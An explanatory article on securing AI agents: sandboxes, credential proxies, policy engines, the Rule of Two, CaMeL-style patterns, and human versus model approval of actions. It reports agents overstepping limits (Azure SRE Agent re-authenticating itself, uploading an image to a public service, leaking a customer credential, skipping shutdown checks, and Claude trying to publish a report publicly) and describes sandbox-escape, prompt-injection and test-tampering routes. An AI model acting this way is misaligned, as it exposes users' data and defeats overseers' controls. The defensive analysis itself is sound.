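If an agent's network access is restricted but its file access is not, it can escape the sandbox. It can change a start-up script, a common program or its own settings. When something outside the sandbox later runs the altered file, it runs with full network access, because the restriction applies only inside the sandbox.

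The 2025 article says that with both limits in place, even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated". But Anthropic's current documentation says the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary", and the leak from Cowork supports this.

Anthropic reports in the same article that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use, because Claude Code can run a command without asking first when the sandbox contains it. Anthropic doesn't say how many people or sessions the 84 percent figure covers. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. Both figures measure interruptions and don't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts may leave people more attentive to those that remain, but neither company reports having tested that.

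### When is a virtual machine worth the cost?

Seatbelt, bubblewrap and ordinary containers all run the agent's code on the same kernel as the rest of the computer. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, memory and devices, so a flaw in it could let malicious code break out. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* compares the options.

| Technology | What separates the agent from the host's kernel | Overhead |
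|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Nothing; both use the same kernel | Very low |
| Container | Nothing; both use the same kernel | Low |
| gVisor | A layer of software that handles most requests before they reach the kernel | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | A kernel of its own | High |

With gVisor, pure computation runs at nearly full speed, but a program that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine, starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 mebibytes of memory.

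Cursor's engineers rejected virtual machines on macOS because of slow starts and memory use. NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation wherever possible, and considers the overhead often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. Keeping one machine for a whole task saves time over starting one for every command, but old credentials and code build up inside it. NVIDIA suggests deleting the environment after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly.

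A virtual machine protects only what stays outside it. Cowork was designed to run code in a virtual machine that could access only the user's chosen folder and Cowork's own settings folder on the host, but the files still left through the permitted address. Anthropic's deployment guide says virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor, because they depend on complex software that can also have flaws.

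### How can an agent use a credential without seeing it?

An agent that can execute commands can print the secrets in its environment variables, which are settings held in memory. Conventional advice is to pass secrets to a program this way so that nobody has to save them to disk, which is reasonable while only the company's own code runs in that environment. NVIDIA's testers found tokens in environment variables, project folders, command histories and the files where command-line tools store logins. In some cases they got agents to reveal the tokens over several messages by presenting the request as troubleshooting.

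The alternative is to keep the credential in a proxy outside the agent's environment. The agent sends its request without the real credential, and the proxy checks the request, adds the credential, forwards it and returns the response. Because the agent never holds the credential, a planted instruction can't make the agent reveal it.

Anthropic uses this arrangement for Claude Code on the web. Inside the sandbox, the agent has a substitute credential that works only with the proxy. When the agent sends code to GitHub, the proxy verifies the substitute, checks that the code is going to the permitted branch and only then attaches the real token. Pluto Security, an outside firm, examined Anthropic's separate service for hosted agents and also reports that stored credentials never enter the sandbox.

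Claude Code can do something similar on a developer's own machine by masking credentials. Commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value in requests to approved hosts. This requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, which is still an experimental feature. The user can also write a pattern to specify which part of a file is secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the whole file readable by default, so a small mistake in the pattern can expose the secret.

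When an agent has to hold a credential itself, NVIDIA recommends giving it a short-lived token that covers only the task, and revoking the token as soon as the work is done. A stolen token would then be usable only briefly.

A compromised agent can't steal the GitHub token, but it can still send harmful code through the proxy to the permitted branch, and the proxy will add the token as usual. AWS tells its customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow.

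### What does a policy engine check?

Sandbox limits do little to restrict what an agent does inside a remote service. If an agent may connect to a customer database, the network proxy can't distinguish a query about one customer from a request to delete all of them. A policy engine can make that distinction if the database tool exposes the two operations as different calls.

A policy engine sits between the agent and its tools. When the model requests a tool call, the engine checks the request and the user's identity against written rules, then passes the call on or rejects it. According to Help Net Security, guidance from SANS and AWS describes having the engine deny calls by default as the most critical pattern in agent security, and suggests writing the rules with Cedar or Open Policy Agent. AWS, which sells such an engine, treats the model as untrusted in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock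 AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* and therefore places the check outside it.

An AWS tutorial, reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub as *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, uses an insurer as its example. Policyholders may look up their own claims, but only adjusters and administrators may see a summary of all claims. The policy engine rejects any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. The insurer therefore needs only two rules. One lets every logged-in user call every tool, and the other bars policyholders from the summary tool.

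The two rules are easy to read, but the first loses much of the benefit of denying by default. If the insurer adds a tool that issues refunds, every policyholder can use it until someone writes a rule forbidding it. Permitting tools one by one takes more work but avoids this problem.

Policy engines suit agents with narrow tools. Octopus Deploy, which makes software for releasing applications, distinguishes the general-purpose agent on a developer's machine from shared agents built for one job. It argues that shared agents' tools are ordinary web services, which companies already know how to secure. A coding agent, by contrast, usually has a tool that runs any command. A policy engine may permit a request to run the tests, but the tests can contain any code.

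### Fixing the bug with a malicious package

Suppose the developer's request passes the access check. The harness starts a fresh virtual machine with a copy of the project, a substitute credential and no other secrets. The agent determines that it needs a package, which an attacker has tampered with.

Installing a package can run code that its author included, so an agent that can install packages can in effect run a stranger's program. NVIDIA advises accepting packages only from repositories that the organisation has validated, and blocking installation from arbitrary addresses. This stops an attack in which the agent gets a package's address from a planted comment, but not one in which the attacker has corrupted a package in the approved repository.

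The attacker's code now runs inside the sandbox. It searches for passwords but finds only the substitute credential, and the proxy blocks its attempt to contact the attacker's server. It can't change the agent's configuration to run a command outside the sandbox, and if it attacks the kernel, it reaches only the virtual machine's kernel. It can still read the whole project and change the source code, because the agent needs to do both to fix the bug.

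When the agent runs the tests, the package's code runs again. A list of permitted commands does not prevent this, because it includes the test command, and NVIDIA found that models acting as reviewers also tend to accept such commands. The attacker's code could insert a hidden flaw into the project and change the tests so that they pass.

The agent then sends its changes to GitHub through the proxy, which confirms that they are going to the permitted branch and adds the real token. A policy engine lets the agent open a pull request but not merge one. So far, every control has worked as intended.

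Confidential information can still leak in several ways. The agent's changes or pull request description could contain confidential text from the project, which would leak through a permitted address if outsiders can read the repository. The risk is greater if the team allowed all of GitHub instead of routing the agent through a proxy that checks the destination, because the attacker's code could then use a credential supplied by the attacker to upload the project to another account. The agent could also disclose confidential information in its chat reply if people other than the developer can read the conversation.

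The pull request also contains the hidden flaw. If a colleague approves the request without noticing the flaw, the attacker's code becomes part of the product and runs wherever the company runs the product, outside the agent's sandbox.

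## What useful work does restriction prevent?

The bug-fix agent could work under tight limits because a developer can say in advance that a bug fix needs one project, a package repository and one branch. What an agent will need to investigate an outage is much harder to predict, since each log it reads may lead it to a different system. Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent for this work. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.

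### A year of running Azure SRE Agent

In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), the Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe what they learned from a year in production. Their team uses least privilege, short-lived credentials and human approval for anything that changes a live system. Mehta and Agarwal write that these measures help but are only half the answer. They would keep human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences and let the agent do much more of the rest alone. If every meaningful action needs approval, they argue, an engineer is still operating the system "one click at a time". The precautions also did not prevent four failures:

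- The agent's GitHub token expired during an early test. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, prompted a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk.
- The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images. It uploaded the picture, a test image, to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- It came across a customer's credential in a code repository, repeated it in its report on the investigation and stored it in memory, marked as off limits.
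- It was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one in which a shutdown had been safe.

No attacker was involved. In three of the cases, the agent lacked something it needed and worked around the problem, which is also what a customer wants from an agent that investigates outages. Narrower permissions would have done little to protect the virtual machine, because the agent was authorized to shut it down.

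The team let the agent improvise inside its own environment and put the controls where it can't reach them. Code the model writes now runs in a small virtual machine, separate from the harness, and outgoing connections are blocked by default. As in Claude Code on the web, a proxy outside that machine adds the real credentials. The agent's tools receive stand-in credentials, each valid for one tool call, one destination and one operation. The role of the person asking determines which tools, memory and credentials the session contains, so a junior user can't use an administrator's access through a shared agent.

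These changes remove some functionality. The agent can still try to upload a screenshot, but the request fails, and the agent can't read the screenshot unless someone gives it an image tool.

They also don't settle which actions the agent may take alone. At present it can read without approval, needs approval for every change and can't delete anything. Mehta and Agarwal find this safe but crude, because restarting a disposable test machine needs the same approval as restarting a critical one. They are building a guard that scores each proposed action by what it does, what it affects and how current and well supported the evidence is. Low-risk actions would proceed, but a person would still have to approve actions that affect critical targets or rest on weak evidence. The engineers call this the least settled part of their design. They prefer deterministic enforcement to a model's judgement,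 but it is hard to write a fixed rule for when the evidence justifies a shutdown.

Customers may run the product under different limits. According to Microsoft's documentation, new agents start with read-only access, and owners add write access for a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription. An older page lists unrestricted network access as the default but recommends it only for short-term work without sensitive data. A customer who never changed the setting may not have had the closed network that Mehta and Agarwal describe.

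Their article explains why the team changed its controls, but it gives no figures for outages resolved, approvals requested or tasks abandoned, so it can't show how much useful work the new controls prevent.

### What does the Rule of Two take away?

Other teams restrict the combination of powers an agent may have. The lethal trifecta suggests a simple rule: an agent may have any two of private data, untrusted content and outside communication, but never all three. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens this. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

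- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state, for example by altering records, or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start afresh partway through, Meta requires supervision, either by a person or through another reliable check.

The trifecta rule and Meta's rule can lead to different decisions about the same agent. Suppose a coding agent reads a downloaded copy of public documentation and works on private systems, but can't send anything out. The trifecta rule allows this because the agent can't leak data. Meta's rule still requires supervision if the agent can change those systems, because an instruction planted in the documentation could make it delete something.

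Each way of complying with Meta's rule costs an agent a different function:

| Agent | Without untrusted input (A) | Without private data or sensitive systems (B) | Without unsupervised changes or messages (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Can't handle mail from new correspondents | Can't draw on earlier messages | Can't send a reply until the user approves it |
| Support agent | Can't take free-form questions from customers | Can't look up a customer's order | Can't cancel an order or file a return alone |
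| Coding agent | Can't read public documentation or outside bug reports | Can't work on private code or live systems | Can't publish code or change a live system alone |

How much this matters depends on the request. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider an email assistant that might be asked to summarise a project's status, tell regular collaborators about a holiday, or answer a message with information from the user's recent mail. The summary requires no outgoing mail. Answering a stranger's question from past mail needs all three properties, so the rule restricts it most. Approving a draft is little trouble at a desk, where the user expects to review it, but harder by voice from a watch. Even a careful reviewer could miss data that an attacker has made the assistant hide in non-printing characters.

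A support agent can't easily avoid untrusted input, because the input comes from customers it can't trust. For a furniture retailer's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest limiting each session to the customer's own data, so that a dishonest customer can't return someone else's sofa. An attacker could still trick a customer into pasting a prompt that leaks the customer's details through a link. The retailer can prevent more of these attacks by accepting only requests similar to those on a prepared list, but then the chatbot will reject reasonable requests that nobody thought to include.

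Meta's example of a coding agent is an internal tool that makes rapid changes to production systems. It keeps its access to sensitive systems and data (B) and its ability to change things (C), but what it reads is filtered by author, and people review material that the filter wrongly excludes. The agent can fix a fault in the company's own code but can't look up how a stranger solved the same error in a public library.

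Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. It might search the web first, then permanently lose outside communication before it opens internal systems. This restores some of the agent's usefulness, but it can't go back online if it later needs to look up an unfamiliar error.

Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two does not cover an agent's own mistakes. If every log the Azure agent read had been trustworthy, the agent could have complied with the rule and still shut down the wrong machine.

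### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers helped develop in 2025, lets an agent work with all three parts of the trifecta but prevents untrusted text from choosing its actions. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user writes "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe".

1. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the available tools, but no emails, calendar entries or other outside text. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, formats the entries and emails them to John Doe.
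2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the calendar entries and stores them as a value that the planning model never sees.
3. Some model has to read the entries to format them. The program passes them to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return text.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and which other values went into it. The formatted schedule therefore still counts as calendar data.
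5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against security policies. A policy could, for instance, refuse to email private data to someone who is not authorised to read it.

If an attacker sends a calendar invitation with an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow the instruction, but it can't forward anything, and the program has no step that forwards email. The Frontier Model Forum describes this protection as deterministic because the interpreter enforces it without having to recognise an attack.

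Policies limit where data may go but can't ensure that it is true, so the attacker can still influence the content. The invitation could make the quarantined model write a false schedule, which John Doe would receive. If the program chooses between actions, such as emailing one person when a meeting is confirmed and another when it isn't, planted text can also affect which action it takes.

### How many tasks does CaMeL prevent?

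A program written in advance can't include a step whose need becomes clear only later. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. They removed tasks that were impossible as written and ran the remaining 112 with five models. Putting CaMeL on every agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points.

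The researchers set no security policies, so these losses come from CaMeL's structure alone. In most failures, the agent had fixed its plan before seeing the data. In some, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned a close match instead, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch. CaMeL also needed extra documentation, because a planning model that never sees a tool's output needs a description of its format in advance.

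In a separate test on tasks adapted from the prompt injection benchmark AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9 percent to 0.2 percent. Most of that gain came from two older models. Without CaMeL, attacks on GPT-5.5 never succeeded, and attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 1.5 percent of the time. A team using a leading model might therefore complete noticeably fewer tasks in order to stop attacks that rarely succeed on this benchmark. However, the benchmark's attacks are weaker than those of a determined adversary, and CaMeL's guarantee is meant to cover attacks that nobody has tried yet.

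Adding policies prevents more useful work. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with no attacks present. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the task.

| Model | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |

The test had only 16 tasks, so the margins of error exceed 20 points, and it did not include a version without CaMeL. When the researchers added attacks, 5 of the 622 scored runs with policies off were compromised, compared with none of the 588 with policies on. In this test, the policies blocked a lot of legitimate work for a small measured gain in security.

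If a user asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on a website and send $50, a policy that accepts only trusted account numbers makes the task impossible, because the number has to come from an untrusted page. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents an agent, Randori, whose planning model can make exceptions for such data before it reads anything from outside. Each exception weakens the security guarantee. Randori completed 75 percent of the runs with GPT-5.2. On the two other models tested, completion fell by about 10 to 12 percentage points without the exceptions.

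Restriction prevents more useful work when agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, since they normally choose each click from what is currently displayed. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model had to prepare for windows and banners it couldn't see. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected agent completed 28 percent on the first try and 57 percent in at least one of five tries.

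The lower figure is the better guide to many real jobs, because an agent can try five ways of changing a font and keep the best, but it can't do the same with a payment. Attackers also kept some influence over which steps in its plan the agent took. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included dismissing cookie notices.

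The loss of useful work may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues generally found smaller losses with more capable models, and Foerster and colleagues found that results depended mainly on the planning model. A better planner can plan for more of what could happen, but it still can't plan for a step it could only learn about from a document it hasn't read.

### Which functions do other design patterns give up?

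CaMeL is one of a family of defenses that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues sort into six patterns. All six require that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from preset actions and never sees their results | Handle requests that the developers did not anticipate |
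| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Add a step because of something it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into independent pieces |
| Dual LLM | A planning model handles untrusted text only by reference, and a model without tools reads it | Change the plan in response to what the text says |
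| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Take a route the program does not contain |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Respond to details that the intermediate query left out |

The same pattern can leave one agent almost as useful as before but remove most of another's value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to leave most uses of the email assistant intact, since a stranger's message should rarely determine what the assistant does next. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer use the results of one query to decide whether to run another.

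The coding agent fares worst in their examples. The safest design they found lets it see outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most. This formatting would probably remove a planted instruction, but it also removes the explanations and worked examples that programmers rely on when they use unfamiliar code.

### Do narrow agents do enough?

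In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that agents are valuable and dangerous for the same reason, which is that they can read private data, understand outside context and take action. McKerchar writes that pilot projects fail when security teams constrain agents too much, but gives no count of failed pilots. According to the article, an agent with a short list of permitted addresses can't research freely or try a new service, and one limited to fixed tools "can't improvise". When McKerchar wrote, no mainstream harness had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern.

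Research gives this complaint some support. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 papers on defences and judged that 34 of the defences can't support tasks in which the user wants the agent to act on what it reads, such as following the instructions in a project's README. They also tested several defences on such tasks. Progent, which enforces written rules about an agent's tool calls, almost eliminated attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool, but the agent's score for completed tasks fell below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent also ran faster than it did without protection, because it refused so many requests early. The test used only GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the score is weak evidence of how a current model would perform under the same rules.

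Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that restriction rules out some useful work. They think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for particular applications. The study by Pan and colleagues suggests that such agents can do many useful jobs, since most of the interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance and most of the deployed agents surveyed ran for 10 steps or fewer. But the study largely missed companies that had abandoned their agents, so it can't show how often narrow agents are inadequate.

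The two sides have different tasks in mind, so they disagree less than they seem to. An agent that prepares insurance approvals can follow the same plan whatever the documents contain. An agent investigating an outage has to choose where to look next based on what it finds in the logs, so a fixed plan would make it mostly useless. For that kind of work, Microsoft's approach of limiting what the agent's actions can reach leaves the agent more useful than fixing its actions in advance, but gives a weaker guarantee about what it will do within those limits.

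Splitting broad work among several narrow agents doesn't preserve the security guarantee each agent has on its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent pasted it into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

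The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack on their benchmark succeeded after that, but the fix lowered completion on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

Teams can also restrict some of an agent's connections more tightly than others. McKerchar advises putting the three to five most sensitive connections, such as payments and identity management, behind fixed tools and protecting the rest more lightly. The agent can still improvise where a mistake would do little harm.

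### Why are permissions that adapt to each task hard to build?

Much of the lost function comes from applying the same fixed limits to every task. An email assistant needs to read the whole inbox to answer one question but only a single message to answer another. Adaptive least privilege would give the assistant each permission when a task requires it and revoke it immediately afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum calls this approach promising but lists it as an open research question.

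Microsoft already has credentials that expire after one operation, and some tools let users grant one-time access to sensitive information. These mechanisms enforce a decision about what the agent may do, which is easier than making that decision correctly for a task nobody has seen before.

If people decide what an agent may do, they have to specify permissions for each task or answer requests as the agent works. Wang and colleagues consider it an open problem how much of this work users will tolerate and whether they can write good policies at all. McKerchar suggests that an agent could propose new tools and permissions in a pull request for a person to review. That suits lasting changes, but a review can take hours, which may be too slow during an outage.

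Software could instead derive the permissions from the user's request, and several of the defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed use a model to do so. This works best when the request makes clear what the task needs, which "Find out why the site is down" does not. The need to restart a database may appear only in a log entry, which an attacker may have written. The model can't determine whether the restart is necessary without reading the log, but the same text that deceives the agent could then deceive the model too.

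Permissions that look harmless individually can also be dangerous together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits in advance to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An attacker could plant an instruction that makes the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. A system that grants permissions one at a time therefore has to check what each one makes possible in combination with the others.

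Withdrawing a permission doesn't undo its effects. When the Azure agent quoted a customer's credential, the secret spread into its memory and investigation notes, and ending the agent's access to the repository would not have removed it from either. An adaptive system therefore has to track what an agent has already read as well as what it may do next. For this reason, in Meta's example of changing configuration mid-session, an agent that has opened internal systems can't regain outside communication.

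Temporary permissions are also hard to use for recurring work. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from the user's inbox. If the agent's permissions expire after each run, someone has to renew them every day, which defeats much of the purpose of automating the job. If they renew automatically, the agent in effect has standing access to an inbox that any stranger can email.

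## Who should approve an agent's actions, a person or another model?

Fixed limits don't settle every decision in advance, such as whether a log entry justifies restarting a database. Coding agents used to ask the user to approve or reject the command when such a decision came up. Since the spring of 2026, Claude Code and Codex have both been able to ask a second model instead.

### Do people read what they approve?

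Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from the 93 percent it reported in March. Practitioners call this problem approval fatigue, meaning people pay less attention when they have to approve many actions.

A high approval rate is consistent with careful review, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless. If one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, which is better evidence of whether they are reading. A plan describes the whole task in terms the user cares about, while an approval prompt may show one line of shell code and interrupt something else. But users can reject a plan simply because it is a poor design, so the 39 percent shows that they are engaged without showing that they are looking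 for danger.

Many users avoid approval prompts. In June 2026, 25 percent of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program, so in practice they allow almost anything.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent skim them and 21 percent approve by default. These answers overlap, and people probably overstate how careful they are. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

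Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't always help, because the prompt may not show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 of those 105, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval.

Experienced users tend to watch the agent instead of checking every step, and they run over 40 percent of sessions on full automatic approval, according to an Anthropic figure cited in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. The newsletter concludes that approving each action can't be the main safeguard. Watching doesn't always prevent damage either, because a user can interrupt a badly planned refactoring halfway but will be too late to stop the deletion of a database.

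### What did 1,053 testers catch?

Anthropic directly measured how well people review permission prompts by testing whether they would reject a clearly dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with such a command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, its automated reviewer, on the same commands.

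| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 percent. Willison points out that auto mode still let 11 percent through. Adding testers like these would barely have reduced that. If a refusal from either had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, which is six more than auto mode alone out of over a thousand. The testers blocked about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5 percent of those it missed.

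Fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, so even fresh testers missed most of them. They were working in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, and a bad approval had no consequences for them. Developers may check commands more carefully when their own files are at risk.

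Anthropic, which sells auto mode, also ran the study. It doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If a few commands recurred, the 1,053 trials are good evidence about people but weaker evidence about auto mode, which would tend to give the same answer each time. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands each reviewer blocked during the sessions. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures, but they would have to account for a very large gap, because the testers would have needed to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match auto mode.

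An independent experiment found people far more alert. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6 percent of these. But the session was short, and the prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient. Overreach was also frequent, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. The low catch rate in Anthropic's study therefore partly reflects the rarity of the danger and the technical prompts, not only how alert people are.

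### How does auto mode decide?

Auto mode, which the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) now lists as the built-in starting mode on every plan, sends only some actions to a model. Anthropic describes three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that permits any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
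2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, since the developer can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the action. This covers shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err towards blocking. Most actions pass at this stage, so the check is usually fast and uses little compute. If the first stage blocks an action, the model reasons through the same material before it gives a final decision.

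Auto mode has more than twenty default rules for what to block, including mass deletion and switching off logs. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The user had asked for the report to be shared but had not authorised making it public, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

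The rules have exceptions for routine work, including installing packages that the project already lists. Resilient Cyber reports that Willison objects to the package exception because it would let in a listed package that an attacker has since corrupted. He prefers a sandbox enforced by the operating system, because a model's verdict can vary.

The limits on what the classifier sees matter as much as its rules. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed to it. Removing the tool output keeps out most planted instructions. If a file contains instructions to post the agent's passwords to a stranger's website and the agent tries to comply, the classifier sees the attempt but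 not the instructions.

In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool output made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. It missed the fewest when shown only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested. In the chosen version, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing context, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard uncommitted work.

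When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person decides. If no one is available, the program stops. The limits matter because each new attempt gives the classifier another chance to be wrong. If it missed 17 percent of dangerous attempts and its errors were independent, an agent that kept trying would have a 43 percent chance of getting one through before the third refusal. The real chance is probably lower, since a classifier that has refused an action is likely to refuse a close variant.

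Auto mode also has hard denials for actions the classifier should refuse even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Hard denials are still probabilistic, because they work only if the classifier correctly identifies an action as forbidden.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex uses a separate agent, instead of the user, to approve requests to go beyond the sandbox. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. The reviewer's mistakes therefore matter only for those requests, but the arrangement depends on well-chosen sandbox limits. OpenAI warns in its *Auto-review* documentation that the feature is not a deterministic guarantee and can make mistakes in adversarial or unusual situations.

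Codex limits repeated attempts by interrupting the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI. The user can then overrule one refusal, but the permission covers only that exact action and a single retry.

### How often is auto mode wrong?

Anthropic tested the March version on actions from its employees' sessions. Auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions (the false-positive rate) and let through 17 percent of 52 overeager actions (the false-negative rate). With only 52 examples, the true false-negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

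The 52 examples also leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it. If the unnoticed actions are also harder for a model to detect, the true miss rate is higher than the measured one.

The table applies the two March rates together to a hypothetical 10,000 agent actions, 10 of them dangerous. That is perhaps a few dozen long sessions. For comparison, the table also applies the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands.

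| Reviewer | Dangerous actions allowed (of 10) | Harmless actions blocked (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 0.7 | 849 |
| Both stages | 1.7 | 40 |
| A person like the testers | 8.6 | Not measured |

The second stage prevents about 800 needless refusals but lets through one more dangerous action. With both stages, auto mode blocks about 48 actions, of which only eight are dangerous. Five out of six refusals are therefore mistakes, even though the false-positive rate is under half a percent. This is tolerable mainly because the agent usually has to retry only once after a mistaken refusal, and nobody is interrupted. Given the uncertainty in the miss rate, between one and three dangerous actions could get through.

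The 10 dangerous actions are only an illustration. If there were 100, about 17 would get through at the same miss rate, so a team that gives its agents vaguer tasks or wider access can let more dangerous actions through even if its reviewer is just as accurate.

The miss rate also depends on how clearly users state what they want. Soon after auto mode's release, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 server-administration requests that were deliberately vague about the target, extent or risk of the work. Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3 percent of those that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 31.9 percent of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload. Most teams give a mix of clear and ambiguous instructions.

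*When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a blog post, quotes OpenAI's figures that its reviewer caught 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of prompt injections. The first figure implies that it missed 9.7 percent, compared with 17 percent for Anthropic's, but the companies used different test sets, so the figures don't show which reviewer is better.

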